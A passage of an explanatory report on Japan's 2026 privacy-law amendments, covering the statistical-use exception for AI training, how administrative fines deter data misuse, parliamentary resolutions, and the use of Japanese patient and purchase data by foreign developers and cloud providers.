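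Under the amendment, the Osaka hospital could not have used the exception to send the developer scans or notes, with or without names. The developer would have had to go to a certified operator, ask patients for consent or work with anonymised records. A retailer could still have shared records of its customers' purchases.

The drawbacks of an exclusion would have depended on its scope. The rule on collecting public web pages applies only to sensitive information, so excluding such information everywhere would have left that rule with nothing to cover and put developers of language models back under the old consent rule. An exclusion limited to transfers between organisations would have avoided this and still met most of the doctors' objections. A milder version could have allowed transfers of medical records only after the hospital had pseudonymised them, as members of the Centrist Reform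 Alliance had urged in the lower house. Matsumoto's point about free-text notes would have applied to that too, but a hospital that couldn't pseudonymise its notes could still have sent the scans.

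## What happens to companies that misuse the data

That amendment failed, so patients will depend on the exception's conditions and on what the Commission does to companies that break them.

The Commission will mostly act after misuse has occurred. According to Watanabe's newsletter on the new statute, the government told parliament that no general technique can prove that a model retains none of the personal information in its training data. It therefore decided against advance reviews and outside audits, and will rely on guidelines, proper agreements between the parties, and investigations. An investigator would face the same technical problem, but could still check contracts, payments and who received the data.

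Penalties protect people only if companies think the regulator will probably catch them and that misuse will leave them worse off, whereas asking for consent protects people before their data is transferred, even if the regulator does nothing.

### The administrative fine

Under the old law, a company that misused data could stop when the Commission told it to and keep what it had earned. In its January 2026 policy paper, the Commission accepted that orders and criminal penalties did too little to deter businesses that make good money by misusing large amounts of data. It proposed a fine that would take the money away, which it could impose without a criminal trial. The fine covers four kinds of conduct:

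1. Giving personal information to someone who is likely to use it for illegal acts or unjust discrimination, or using it at such a person's request.
2. Obtaining personal information by deception or other improper means, and then using it.
3. Passing personal data to a third party without the consent the law requires.
4. Breaking the terms of the statistical-use exception, by using the data for something else or passing it on.

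In each case the company must have received money or another financial benefit for the conduct, or for agreeing to stop it. The latter would cover a website that publishes the names of people who went bankrupt and charges them to take their names down.

The Commission can fine the company only if the company also failed to take due care to prevent the violation, the data concerned more than 1,000 people, and the harm to their rights was more than minor. A clinic that sold the records of 900 HIV patients could not be fined, though it might still face an order or prosecution. PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* notes that the law also applies to foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan while selling to them. However, collecting a fine abroad may be difficult.

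Many disputes over AI will probably depend on whether a company took due care. An upper house member asked about a provider that hands over data because a developer promises to train a model with it, but the developer instead builds profiles of individuals. The government replied that a provider that had taken due care would probably avoid a fine, but one that had simply believed the developer might be fined. Watanabe advises providers to get the developer's purpose, data needs and security arrangements in writing, reserve the right to audit, and check later that the developer is doing what its public notice describes. If hospitals follow this advice for fear of a fine, they will do some of the advance checking that the statute does not require.

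Developers also get some protection. The government said a business that took the necessary and reasonable technical measures would not automatically be in breach if its model still revealed something about individuals, for instance because of a rare combination of facts. If a carefully trained model repeated the note about the fisherman in Aomori, the developer might pay nothing, which is fair if it did what it could but does not help the fisherman.

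The fine equals the benefit the company received. The Commission raises it if the company has been fined before and lowers it if the company reports its own violation. When a company sells a list, the contract shows the benefit. The benefit is much harder to calculate when a developer uses hospital records to improve a product that it had not mentioned in its notice, because someone has to work out how much of the product's income came from the misuse. A hospital that carelessly gives away named records for free gains nothing, so there is no benefit for the Commission to take.

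### A sale of 200,000 records

Suppose a developer obtains the purchase records of 200,000 customers from a retailer under the exception. Instead of training a model, it sells the records to an advertising company for ¥30 million. The developer has deliberately broken the terms of the exception, and the number of people affected is far above the threshold. If the Commission finds the harm serious enough, the fine is ¥30 million.

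A developer that was certain the Commission would find out would have no reason to sell, because it would end up where it started. But if the chance of detection is p, its average profit from such a sale is

¥30 million − p × ¥30 million = (1 − p) × ¥30 million

If a company's chance of being fined for misusing data is p, and the fine equals what it gained, its expected profit is the gain times (1 − p). This is more than zero whenever p is less than 1. To remove the expected profit, the fine would have to be the gain divided by p.

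| Chance of detection | Average profit with a fine equal to the gain | Fine needed to remove the profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ¥0 | ¥30 million |
| 50% | ¥15 million | ¥60 million |
| 10% | ¥27 million | ¥300 million |
| 1% | ¥29.7 million | ¥3 billion |

Nobody knows the real chance, but it is certainly below 100%. The customers may not know that the retailer passed on their records, and neither the buyer nor the seller has much reason to tell them.

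The increase for repeat offenders helps a little, but only after the Commission has caught the company once. If it were 50%, as in Japan's law on misleading advertising, the fine for a second sale would be ¥45 million, and the sale would still be profitable on average if the chance of detection was below two-thirds. The reduction for self-reporting is not much of an incentive either. At a 10% chance of detection, staying silent costs the developer an average of ¥3 million, so reporting would save money only if the reduction was more than 90%. Reporting would become more attractive once an employee threatened to talk or the Commission started asking questions.

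Tax rules could make the fine a somewhat stronger deterrent. In its *令和９年度税制改正要望事項* (2026), a request for changes to tax law, the Commission asked that companies not be allowed to deduct the fine from their taxable income, because a deduction would defeat the fine's purpose. At a tax rate of about 30%, the developer would keep ¥21 million of its ¥30 million if nobody found out. If the Commission found out, the developer would also pay the full ¥30 million fine and end up ¥9 million worse off than without the sale. The sale would therefore lose money on average only if the chance of detection was above 70%. That is an improvement, but 70% is still a very high detection rate for a secret sale.

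For the most serious violations, European Union regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This maximum does not depend on how much the company gained. At ¥180 to the euro, €20 million is ¥3.6 billion, or 120 times what the developer earned. A fine of that size would remove the profit even if regulators detected only one sale in a hundred. For a company with a turnover of ¥1 trillion, the maximum would be ¥40 billion.

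European regulators often fine companies far less than the maximum, so the comparison exaggerates what the developer would probably pay in Europe. Uga, the professor of information law who defended the exception for public web pages, accepts this but thinks a high maximum still deters companies, because they have to plan for the worst case. In Japan, the most a company could lose from the fine alone is roughly the money it made from the misuse.

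### Orders, prosecution and publicity

The Commission can also order the developer to stop, and the amendments make this easier. Previously the Commission normally had to issue a recommendation first. It could give an order only if the company ignored the recommendation without good reason and serious harm to people's rights was imminent. Under the amendments, a risk of serious harm will be enough, and the Commission can skip the recommendation if the harm is imminent.

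The Commission will also be able to order a company to notify the people affected or announce the violation publicly. Some companies may fear this more than the fine. At ¥110 a letter, writing to 200,000 customers would cost ¥22 million, and the customers could then complain, sue or shop elsewhere. A well-known retailer might lose far more than ¥30 million in business. But a list broker unknown to the public has little reputation to lose, and such companies are also the most likely to sell records secretly.

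If a company continues the violation, the Commission will have a legal basis for asking cloud, hosting and search providers to help stop it. These are only requests, though Watanabe expects them to be influential in practice.

The amendments also strengthen the criminal law. The table gives the maximum penalties for individuals.

| Conduct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Improperly supplying or misappropriating personal data for gain | 1 year in prison or ¥500,000 | 2 years or ¥1 million |
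| Doing the same in order to harm someone | Outside this offence | 2 years or ¥1 million |
| Obtaining personal information by deception, violence, threats or breaching the holder's controls, for gain or to cause harm | No separate offence | 2 years or ¥1 million |
| Lying to a seller that has to check who is buying data under the opt-out system, and why | No penalty | ¥100,000, as a non-criminal penalty |

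A ¥1 million fine is small compared with a ¥30 million sale, but two years in prison may matter a great deal to a manager. Since a 2020 reform, courts can also fine a company up to ¥100 million for improperly supplying a database or defying an order. If every detected sale led to both that maximum and the administrative fine, the developer would lose ¥130 million when caught, and selling would be unprofitable on average if the chance of detection were above about 23%.

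Uga says that in practice, criminal penalties for breaking administrative rules hardly function in Japan, because police and prosecutors are busy with ordinary crime. He still welcomes the new offence of improper acquisition, because a company could often avoid punishment under the old law by stopping when it received an order.

Some of the penalty provisions take effect on 17 January 2027, including the one on lying to a data seller. The administrative fine takes effect with the main part of the law, by July 2028, and will not apply to anything a company did before it took effect.

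### Poor security and group lawsuits

The fine does not cover poor security. If hackers steal 20,000 patients' scans from the Osaka developer because it never updated its software, the Commission can order improvements but cannot impose the new fine. The fine also doesn't apply when a company uses data for a purpose it never announced or collects sensitive information without consent, unless the conduct falls under one of the four headings.

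The Commission's English *Summary of the FY2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a working group on fines and collective redress that reported in December 2024. Mikishi Daimon, a Communist member of the upper house, told a committee there on 24 June 2026 that the group's report had included security failures as grounds for fines, and that the government dropped them because business objected. *課徴金制度 後退させぬ* (2026), Shimbun Akahata's account of the exchange, also reports consumer groups' complaint that the omission greatly weakens the deterrent against leaks.

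Daimon's party opposed the bill, but others describe the same pressure. Shimpo (新保), in *個人情報保護法の制度的課題と令和7年改正に向けた考察*, mentions that businesses opposed the fine while the Commission was still preparing its proposals. In its digital plan of June 2025, the Cabinet also asked for a bill that would not unduly discourage economic activity. Lobbying very probably helped narrow the fine, although this doesn't make the government's stated reasons false.

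According to Watanabe's summary of the debates, the government gave two reasons for not fining companies for poor security. The first was that security failures range from deliberate neglect to honest mistakes, so fining them all would be disproportionate. The second was that it is hard to calculate how much a company saved by neglecting security. The first reason is weak, because the due-care condition already protects companies that make honest mistakes. The second difficulty is real, but it arises only because the government chose to base the fine on the company's gain. European regulators can fine companies for poor security without working out what they saved.

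Critics called the fine too low and too narrow. The government replied that a first system had to be a "small start" and promised to reconsider the amount and the conditions in the reviews that the law requires every three years. Starting small is reasonable when a regulator has never imposed such fines and will have to defend its calculations. But the three-year period begins when the law takes effect, so the first review may not come until 2031, while companies can use the exception from the first day.

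The Commission had also proposed letting approved consumer organisations sue to stop violations and recover compensation. It shelved the idea in January 2026. In its policy paper, it cited the state of relations between the groups concerned and the problem of fitting a law about individual rights into a system built for consumer disputes. Instead, it wanted consumer groups to pass complaints on to companies, and it promised to improve its telephone advice line.

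Group lawsuits might have deterred the developer more than anything in the law. People can still sue on their own, but most won't hire a lawyer over a few thousand yen. A group lawsuit that won ¥3,000 for each of the 200,000 customers would cost the developer ¥600 million, or 20 times what it earned.

Business groups feared that there would be many such cases. Uga thinks past experience shows this fear is groundless. People made the same prediction about Japan's freedom of information law, which has led to fewer than 20 lawsuits a year on average. Approved consumer groups bring about five cases a year to stop unlawful business practices, and about one a year to establish that a company owes consumers money. He adds that the main complaint about these powers is that groups use them too little. His figures support his argument well, but they also suggest that group lawsuits would have reached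 only a few of the worst violations.

### Uga's assessment

Uga gave his interview on 28 May, two days after the lower house passed the bill. He considered the enforcement measures the bill's best feature, because people abroad had described Japanese law as toothless and he thought the old conditions for orders were far too strict. But he would have gone further on several points. He saw no need to keep recommendations as the normal first step, because nobody can fully erase personal information once it has spread online. He also thought the Commission should be able to give orders to cloud and search companies, not just make requests.

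Uga mainly regretted the narrow fine and the lack of group lawsuits. He pointed out that a company could spend very little on security, undercut its competitors, leak its customers' data and still keep what it had saved. Companies that had paid for proper security would find this hard to accept. Uga advises a large law firm and supports the statistical-use exception, so his criticism of the fine does not come from general hostility to business or AI.

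### The Commission's staff and record

The Commission has about 240 staff, according to Uga, who doubts that they can catch every violation. In the year to March 2026, it received 19,417 reports of data breaches from companies and public bodies, 7.6% fewer than the year before, and issued guidance or advice 506 times (MLex, *Japan privacy regulator highlights law review, fewer breach notifications*, 2026). The breach reports amount to about 80 for each member of staff, including those who write rules or work on international agreements.

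The reports are also of little use for estimating how many secret sales the Commission would detect, because organisations report their own breaches, usually after a cyberattack or a mistake. A developer that sells records on purpose will not report itself unless it hopes for a smaller fine.

The Commission has rarely used its strongest power, the emergency order, which requires no prior recommendation. Uga counted one in about 20 years. *個人情報保護委員会「令和７年度年次報告」のご報告* (2026), a newsletter by Watanabe and Koshida (越田), mentions an emergency order against a list broker in the year to March 2026, presumably the same one. The old law's strict conditions partly explain this record, so the number of orders may rise once the new conditions apply. But the Commission will also have to check public notices, investigate AI developers and calculate gains from misuse.

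The Commission was already short of capacity. Its *2026年度行政事業レビューシート* (2026), a review of its own spending, mentions a continuing need to strengthen its organisation and expertise because its work grew in April 2023, when local governments came under the national privacy law. More investigators would deter more misuse even if fines stayed the same, because companies would be more likely to be caught.

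### The committees' resolutions

Both committees asked for more staff and money for the Commission in the last of the 14 points in the resolutions they attached to the bill. Five parties jointly proposed the lower house resolution, including the Centrist Reform Alliance, which opposed the bill. Seven groups proposed the upper house resolution after the committee had rejected the amendment on sensitive information. Watanabe attributes that amendment to the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and a small group called Okinawa no Kaze. He sees the resolution partly as a way to have the Commission's rules and guidelines provide the safeguards that parliament had left out of the law.

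Most of the first nine points concern how the Commission should write and apply its rules, for example on statistical use, medical records, children and face data. The fifth is that the government should keep studying rules on profiling, because companies can now infer facts such as a person's beliefs from browsing and shopping records. The government considers the existing ban on improper use and the laws against discrimination in particular fields to be enough for now.

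Points 10 to 13 deal with leaks and enforcement:

- The Commission's rules should state clearly when a company may use an alternative to telling people about a leak.
- The Commission should watch list brokers closely, and act quickly with emergency orders and fines if their data ends up on lists that criminals use.
- It should publish clear guidelines on fines and make sure that it can establish what repeat offenders earned.
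- The government should continue to consider lawsuits by consumer groups.

The two committees differed most on fines. In May, the lower house committee wanted the guidelines to prevent companies from becoming too cautious. The upper house committee left this out in July. It asked the government to consider changing the size of the fines in future, and to keep reviewing the conditions that limit them, taking into account how the Commission uses its powers.

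## Whether foreign companies could use the data too

Foreign companies can use the statistical-use exception on nearly the same terms as Japanese ones. This is awkward for Matsumoto, who defended the bill as a way to avoid depending on AI from abroad.

### What a foreign company has to do

Suppose an American company asks the Osaka hospital for the same 20,000 patients' scans that the Osaka developer requested. It has to meet the same conditions on notices, the written agreement, statistical use and passing data on. It also has to maintain a system that protects the data about as well as Japanese law requires. Companies normally do this through a contract or the internal rules of their corporate group.

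Such systems already exist for ordinary transfers. The Commission's guideline on transfers abroad lists three routes: the person's consent, a recipient in a country whose law Japan considers equal to its own, or a recipient with an equivalent system. Parliament tightened the rules for these routes in 2020, as Matsuo (松尾, 2022) explains in *令和2年改正 越境移転データの取扱いの実務*. Japan recognises EU law as equal but not US law, so American companies usually need consent or an equivalent system.

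A business that sends data to a recipient with such a system must make sure the recipient keeps to the standard. Ordinarily it must also explain its arrangements to people whose data it sends, if they ask. Under the exception it must publish the information instead, according to Watanabe's newsletter on the new statute. That is probably better for patients, who would seldom know to ask.

An American company could also receive the scans through a subsidiary in Japan. The subsidiary could not give them to its parent for the parent's own models, because the exception allows only one transfer. But a model that kept no link to individuals would not be personal data, so the subsidiary could train one and send it to the United States, where the parent could benefit from it even though the records stayed in Japan.

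Foreign developers can also collect sensitive information from public Japanese web pages if they publish the required notice. The upper house committee expressly included foreign companies when it asked the Commission to monitor these notices and demand reports where necessary. The lower house committee had not mentioned foreign companies.

### The "digital colony" objection

*Japanese lawmakers clash over AI-related privacy risks in data-protection bill* (Sakamaki, 2026) described a debate in which the opposition warned about privacy and the ruling parties argued that the changes would speed up data-driven business. But according to Watanabe's account of the debates, the members who raised fears about foreign companies included some from both the Democratic Party for the People, which supported the bill, and Sanseito, a nationalist party that opposed it.

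These members asked about companies with links to foreign intelligence services and about Japan becoming a "digital colony". They also asked whether Japan needed its own version of the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign interests to register with the government. A register could expose hidden lobbying, but it would do little to stop a company from quietly collecting data.

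The argument about dependence starts from computing power. A developer that can train larger models and run many more experiments will get more value from the same data. Computing power gives American companies a large advantage in general language models, but it matters much less in health, where training a model takes little of it. The Osaka developer's American rival would have an advantage mainly because of its experience, existing customers and records from other countries.

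Critics also point out, correctly, that the law lets foreign developers use Japanese data on the same terms as Japanese developers. Even so, Japanese retailers that can now pool their purchase records may gain more from the exception than a big American platform that never needed to pool data.

Critics conclude from these two points that the law could deepen the dependence it is meant to prevent. That follows only if foreign developers gain at the expense of Japanese ones. Unlike land or ore, data can be shared without being used up, so the hospital can give the same scans to both developers. The Osaka developer might be able to build a good cancer model for the first time, even if an American company built one too.

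But the two developers would then compete for the same customers. If the American product was better or cheaper, the Osaka developer might never earn back its costs and might close, leaving Japan with better cancer software than before but no supplier of its own. The law could therefore improve the AI that Japanese people use while making the country more dependent on foreign suppliers. The critics' argument is strong enough that supporters of the bill need to answer it.

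### Why the two parties voted differently

The Democratic Party for the People accepted the case for using more data but wanted clear rules and effective enforcement. It helped sponsor the lower house committee's resolution. Sanseito objected on grounds of digital sovereignty and economic security.

Sanseito also opposed a companion bill on data held by the state. Under the government's outline of that bill, ministers certify companies' plans to use such data, and certified companies can then ask ministries for it. The Centrist Reform Alliance supported the companion bill and opposed only the privacy bill, mainly because of medical records.

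The parties' votes suggest that they disagree about whether conditions can control a foreign company. If conditions can, it makes sense to pass the bill and press the Commission to write good rules. If foreign access is itself the problem, better rules won't solve it, and the Commission has no obvious power to exclude companies by nationality.

### The government's replies

The government said that the exception did not loosen the rules on transfers abroad. The rules specific to foreign transfers are about as strict as before, but the exception still lets more Japanese data go abroad without consent. Under the old law, a hospital normally needed patients' consent to pass on their records, whether to a Japanese company or to an American one with a suitable system. The exception removes that requirement for both.

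Members also feared that a company under a foreign government's control might collect data in the name of statistics and use it for intelligence or to profile Japanese people. According to Watanabe's slides on the amendments, the government's answer is that where a foreign government might gain access, the business sending the data must either inform the people concerned and get their consent, or manage the risk through contracts and supervision.

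A contract can't override the law of the recipient's country. China's 2017 intelligence law, for example, requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. The hospital would protect its patients better by limiting what the recipient holds. It could remove identifying details, or have the foreign developer train the model on computers the hospital controls.

The government also relied on the security duties, the public notices, the ban on other uses and the new fines. These are reasonable protections against a company that wants to make money. They are weaker against espionage, because a company that secretly profiled people unpaid for its government would have no financial gain for the Commission to take.

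The government also promised to work with the police, other ministries and foreign authorities. Cooperation with a foreign regulator could help if a rogue company was also breaking the rules of the regulator's country, but it would be of little use if the company was acting for that country's government.

Ministers have more control over data the state holds. For instance, the government said it would refuse to provide such data if doing so would harm the public interest. It did not claim a similar power to refuse access to the Osaka hospital's scans.

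### Why the government did not require reciprocity

A reciprocity rule would let foreign companies use Japanese data only if their home countries gave Japanese companies similar access. The government told parliament that it did not plan such a rule at this stage.

This fits Japan's long-standing policy. In 2019 Japan proposed "Data Free Flow with Trust", the idea that data should move freely between countries that protect it adequately. The Commission wrote in a review of its spending on international work that it does not take part in exclusive approaches and wants different countries' privacy systems to work together. A ban on American recipients might also conflict with the 2019 digital trade agreement between Japan and the United States, which prohibits most restrictions on moving data across borders for business.

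Reciprocity would have done little to reduce dependence on the United States. American hospitals can already share patient records with identifying details removed, under certain conditions, so American companies might well have qualified. The rule would probably have affected Chinese companies more, because China requires a government security review for many large exports of personal data.

A rule based on ownership would be hard to apply to some companies. SoftBank and OpenAI, for example, jointly own a company in Japan that sells OpenAI's technology to Japanese businesses. Officials would have to decide whether that company was Japanese and whether its reliance on models built in California mattered.

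### Collecting fines from foreign companies

If a foreign company misuses the scans, the Commission can have a Japanese consulate deliver an order to pay the fine. If the company has assets in Japan, the government can seize them under the ordinary rules for enforcing debts. The government admitted in parliament that collecting the money would be difficult if the company had no assets there. It proposed more staff for the Commission and more cooperation with foreign regulators.

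PwC Legal Japan notes that the law applies to companies abroad only through their business with people in Japan, so some recipients may fall outside it. It might not cover, for example, an American start-up that trained a model on the Osaka scans but sold it only to American hospitals. The Osaka hospital's contract would then be the main protection, and the hospital might have to enforce it in an American court.

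The Commission is least likely to have trouble collecting penalties from the companies that dominate AI, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon all have large businesses in Japan with assets it could seize. But critics in parliament doubted that giving up the gains from a violation would deter companies of that size. The government replied that very large fines might discourage Japanese companies from using data, but avoiding such fines protected foreign companies too.

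The hardest cases will be small companies with no presence in Japan. The Commission has a new power to ask cloud and hosting providers for help, which its secretariat presented to an advisory committee on international data governance in March 2026. A Japanese host would probably comply, but a foreign one could ignore the request. The Commission can more easily act against the hospital, which might be fined if it was paid for the scans and did not check the recipient.

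Enforcement also addresses only part of the "digital colony" objection. It can deter a foreign company from selling Japanese patients' records, but it can't stop one that follows the rules from building the best cancer model and taking the whole Japanese market.

### Training on a foreign cloud service

Even if the hospital chooses the Osaka developer, the scans may end up on a foreign company's machines. A small developer is unlikely to own enough chips to train a large model, so it may rent them from an American cloud provider. How the law applies depends on what the provider does with the data.

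| What the cloud provider does | How the law treats it | What this means for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Rents out machines, with a contract and access controls that keep it from handling the data | As neither a recipient nor a contractor | The developer must keep the data secure itself |
| Handles the data on the developer's instructions, for example by preparing it for training | As a contractor, which may not use the data for anything else | The developer must supervise the provider and follow the rules on transfers abroad where they apply |
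| Uses the data to improve its own models | As going beyond a contractor's job | The developer cannot permit it, because the exception allows only one transfer |

Lawyers call the first arrangement the "cloud exception". It comes from the Commission's published Q&A, and the 2026 amendments leave it in place. But the Commission warned in March 2024 that cloud providers that handle personal data have to follow the law. Watanabe expects stricter scrutiny of what providers actually do. For example, an AI service that studies its customers' inputs to improve its models would be hard to fit within the exception.

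Members of parliament asked whether foreign authorities could seize data while it was being used to train AI on an overseas cloud. The government repeated that the rules on transfers abroad still applied and said it would supervise companies' security measures. Watanabe advises companies to check where their contractors and subcontractors are, where they store the data, and which governments could demand it.

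He also warns that choosing a data centre in Japan is not enough to show that the data is safe. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American authorities with a suitable legal order demand data from American providers even if it is stored abroad. Encryption protects stored files if only the developer has the key, but in ordinary training the machines have to decrypt the data. Using a Japanese provider such as Sakura Internet would reduce this risk, if the provider had enough chips available.

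### Who chooses the recipient

The bill's supporters have a good reply to the fear that foreigners will simply take the data. Japanese hospitals and companies choose who gets their unpublished records, so the Osaka hospital can refuse the American company. It can also ask for payment, free use of the software or a copy of the finished model to run on its own computers. A copy would let the hospital keep using the model even if the US government ordered the company to stop serving foreigners.

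Japanese patients might also be better off if foreign companies had the data. Stomach cancer is much more common in Japan than in the United States, so a model trained mainly on data from American patients would have relatively few cases to learn from. Training it on Japanese scans too could make it more accurate for patients in Japan, who would benefit from early detection regardless of the developer's nationality.

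But the hospital chooses only for itself and its patients. If the American software is slightly better, each hospital has good reason to choose it, and no single hospital can keep a Japanese supplier in business. If thousands of hospitals choose the American software, Japan could end up with the dependence Matsumoto warned about. The hospital's right to refuse also doesn't protect public web pages, which foreign developers can copy without its permission.

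The government could change the hospitals' incentives without banning foreign companies. For example, it could help pay for preparing records if the developer agreed to leave a working copy of its model in Japan. SoftBank and Google would face the same condition, and hospitals could keep running the model if a foreign supplier withdrew. The 2026 amendments contain no such condition, so for now whether a copy stays in Japan depends on what each hospital negotiates.
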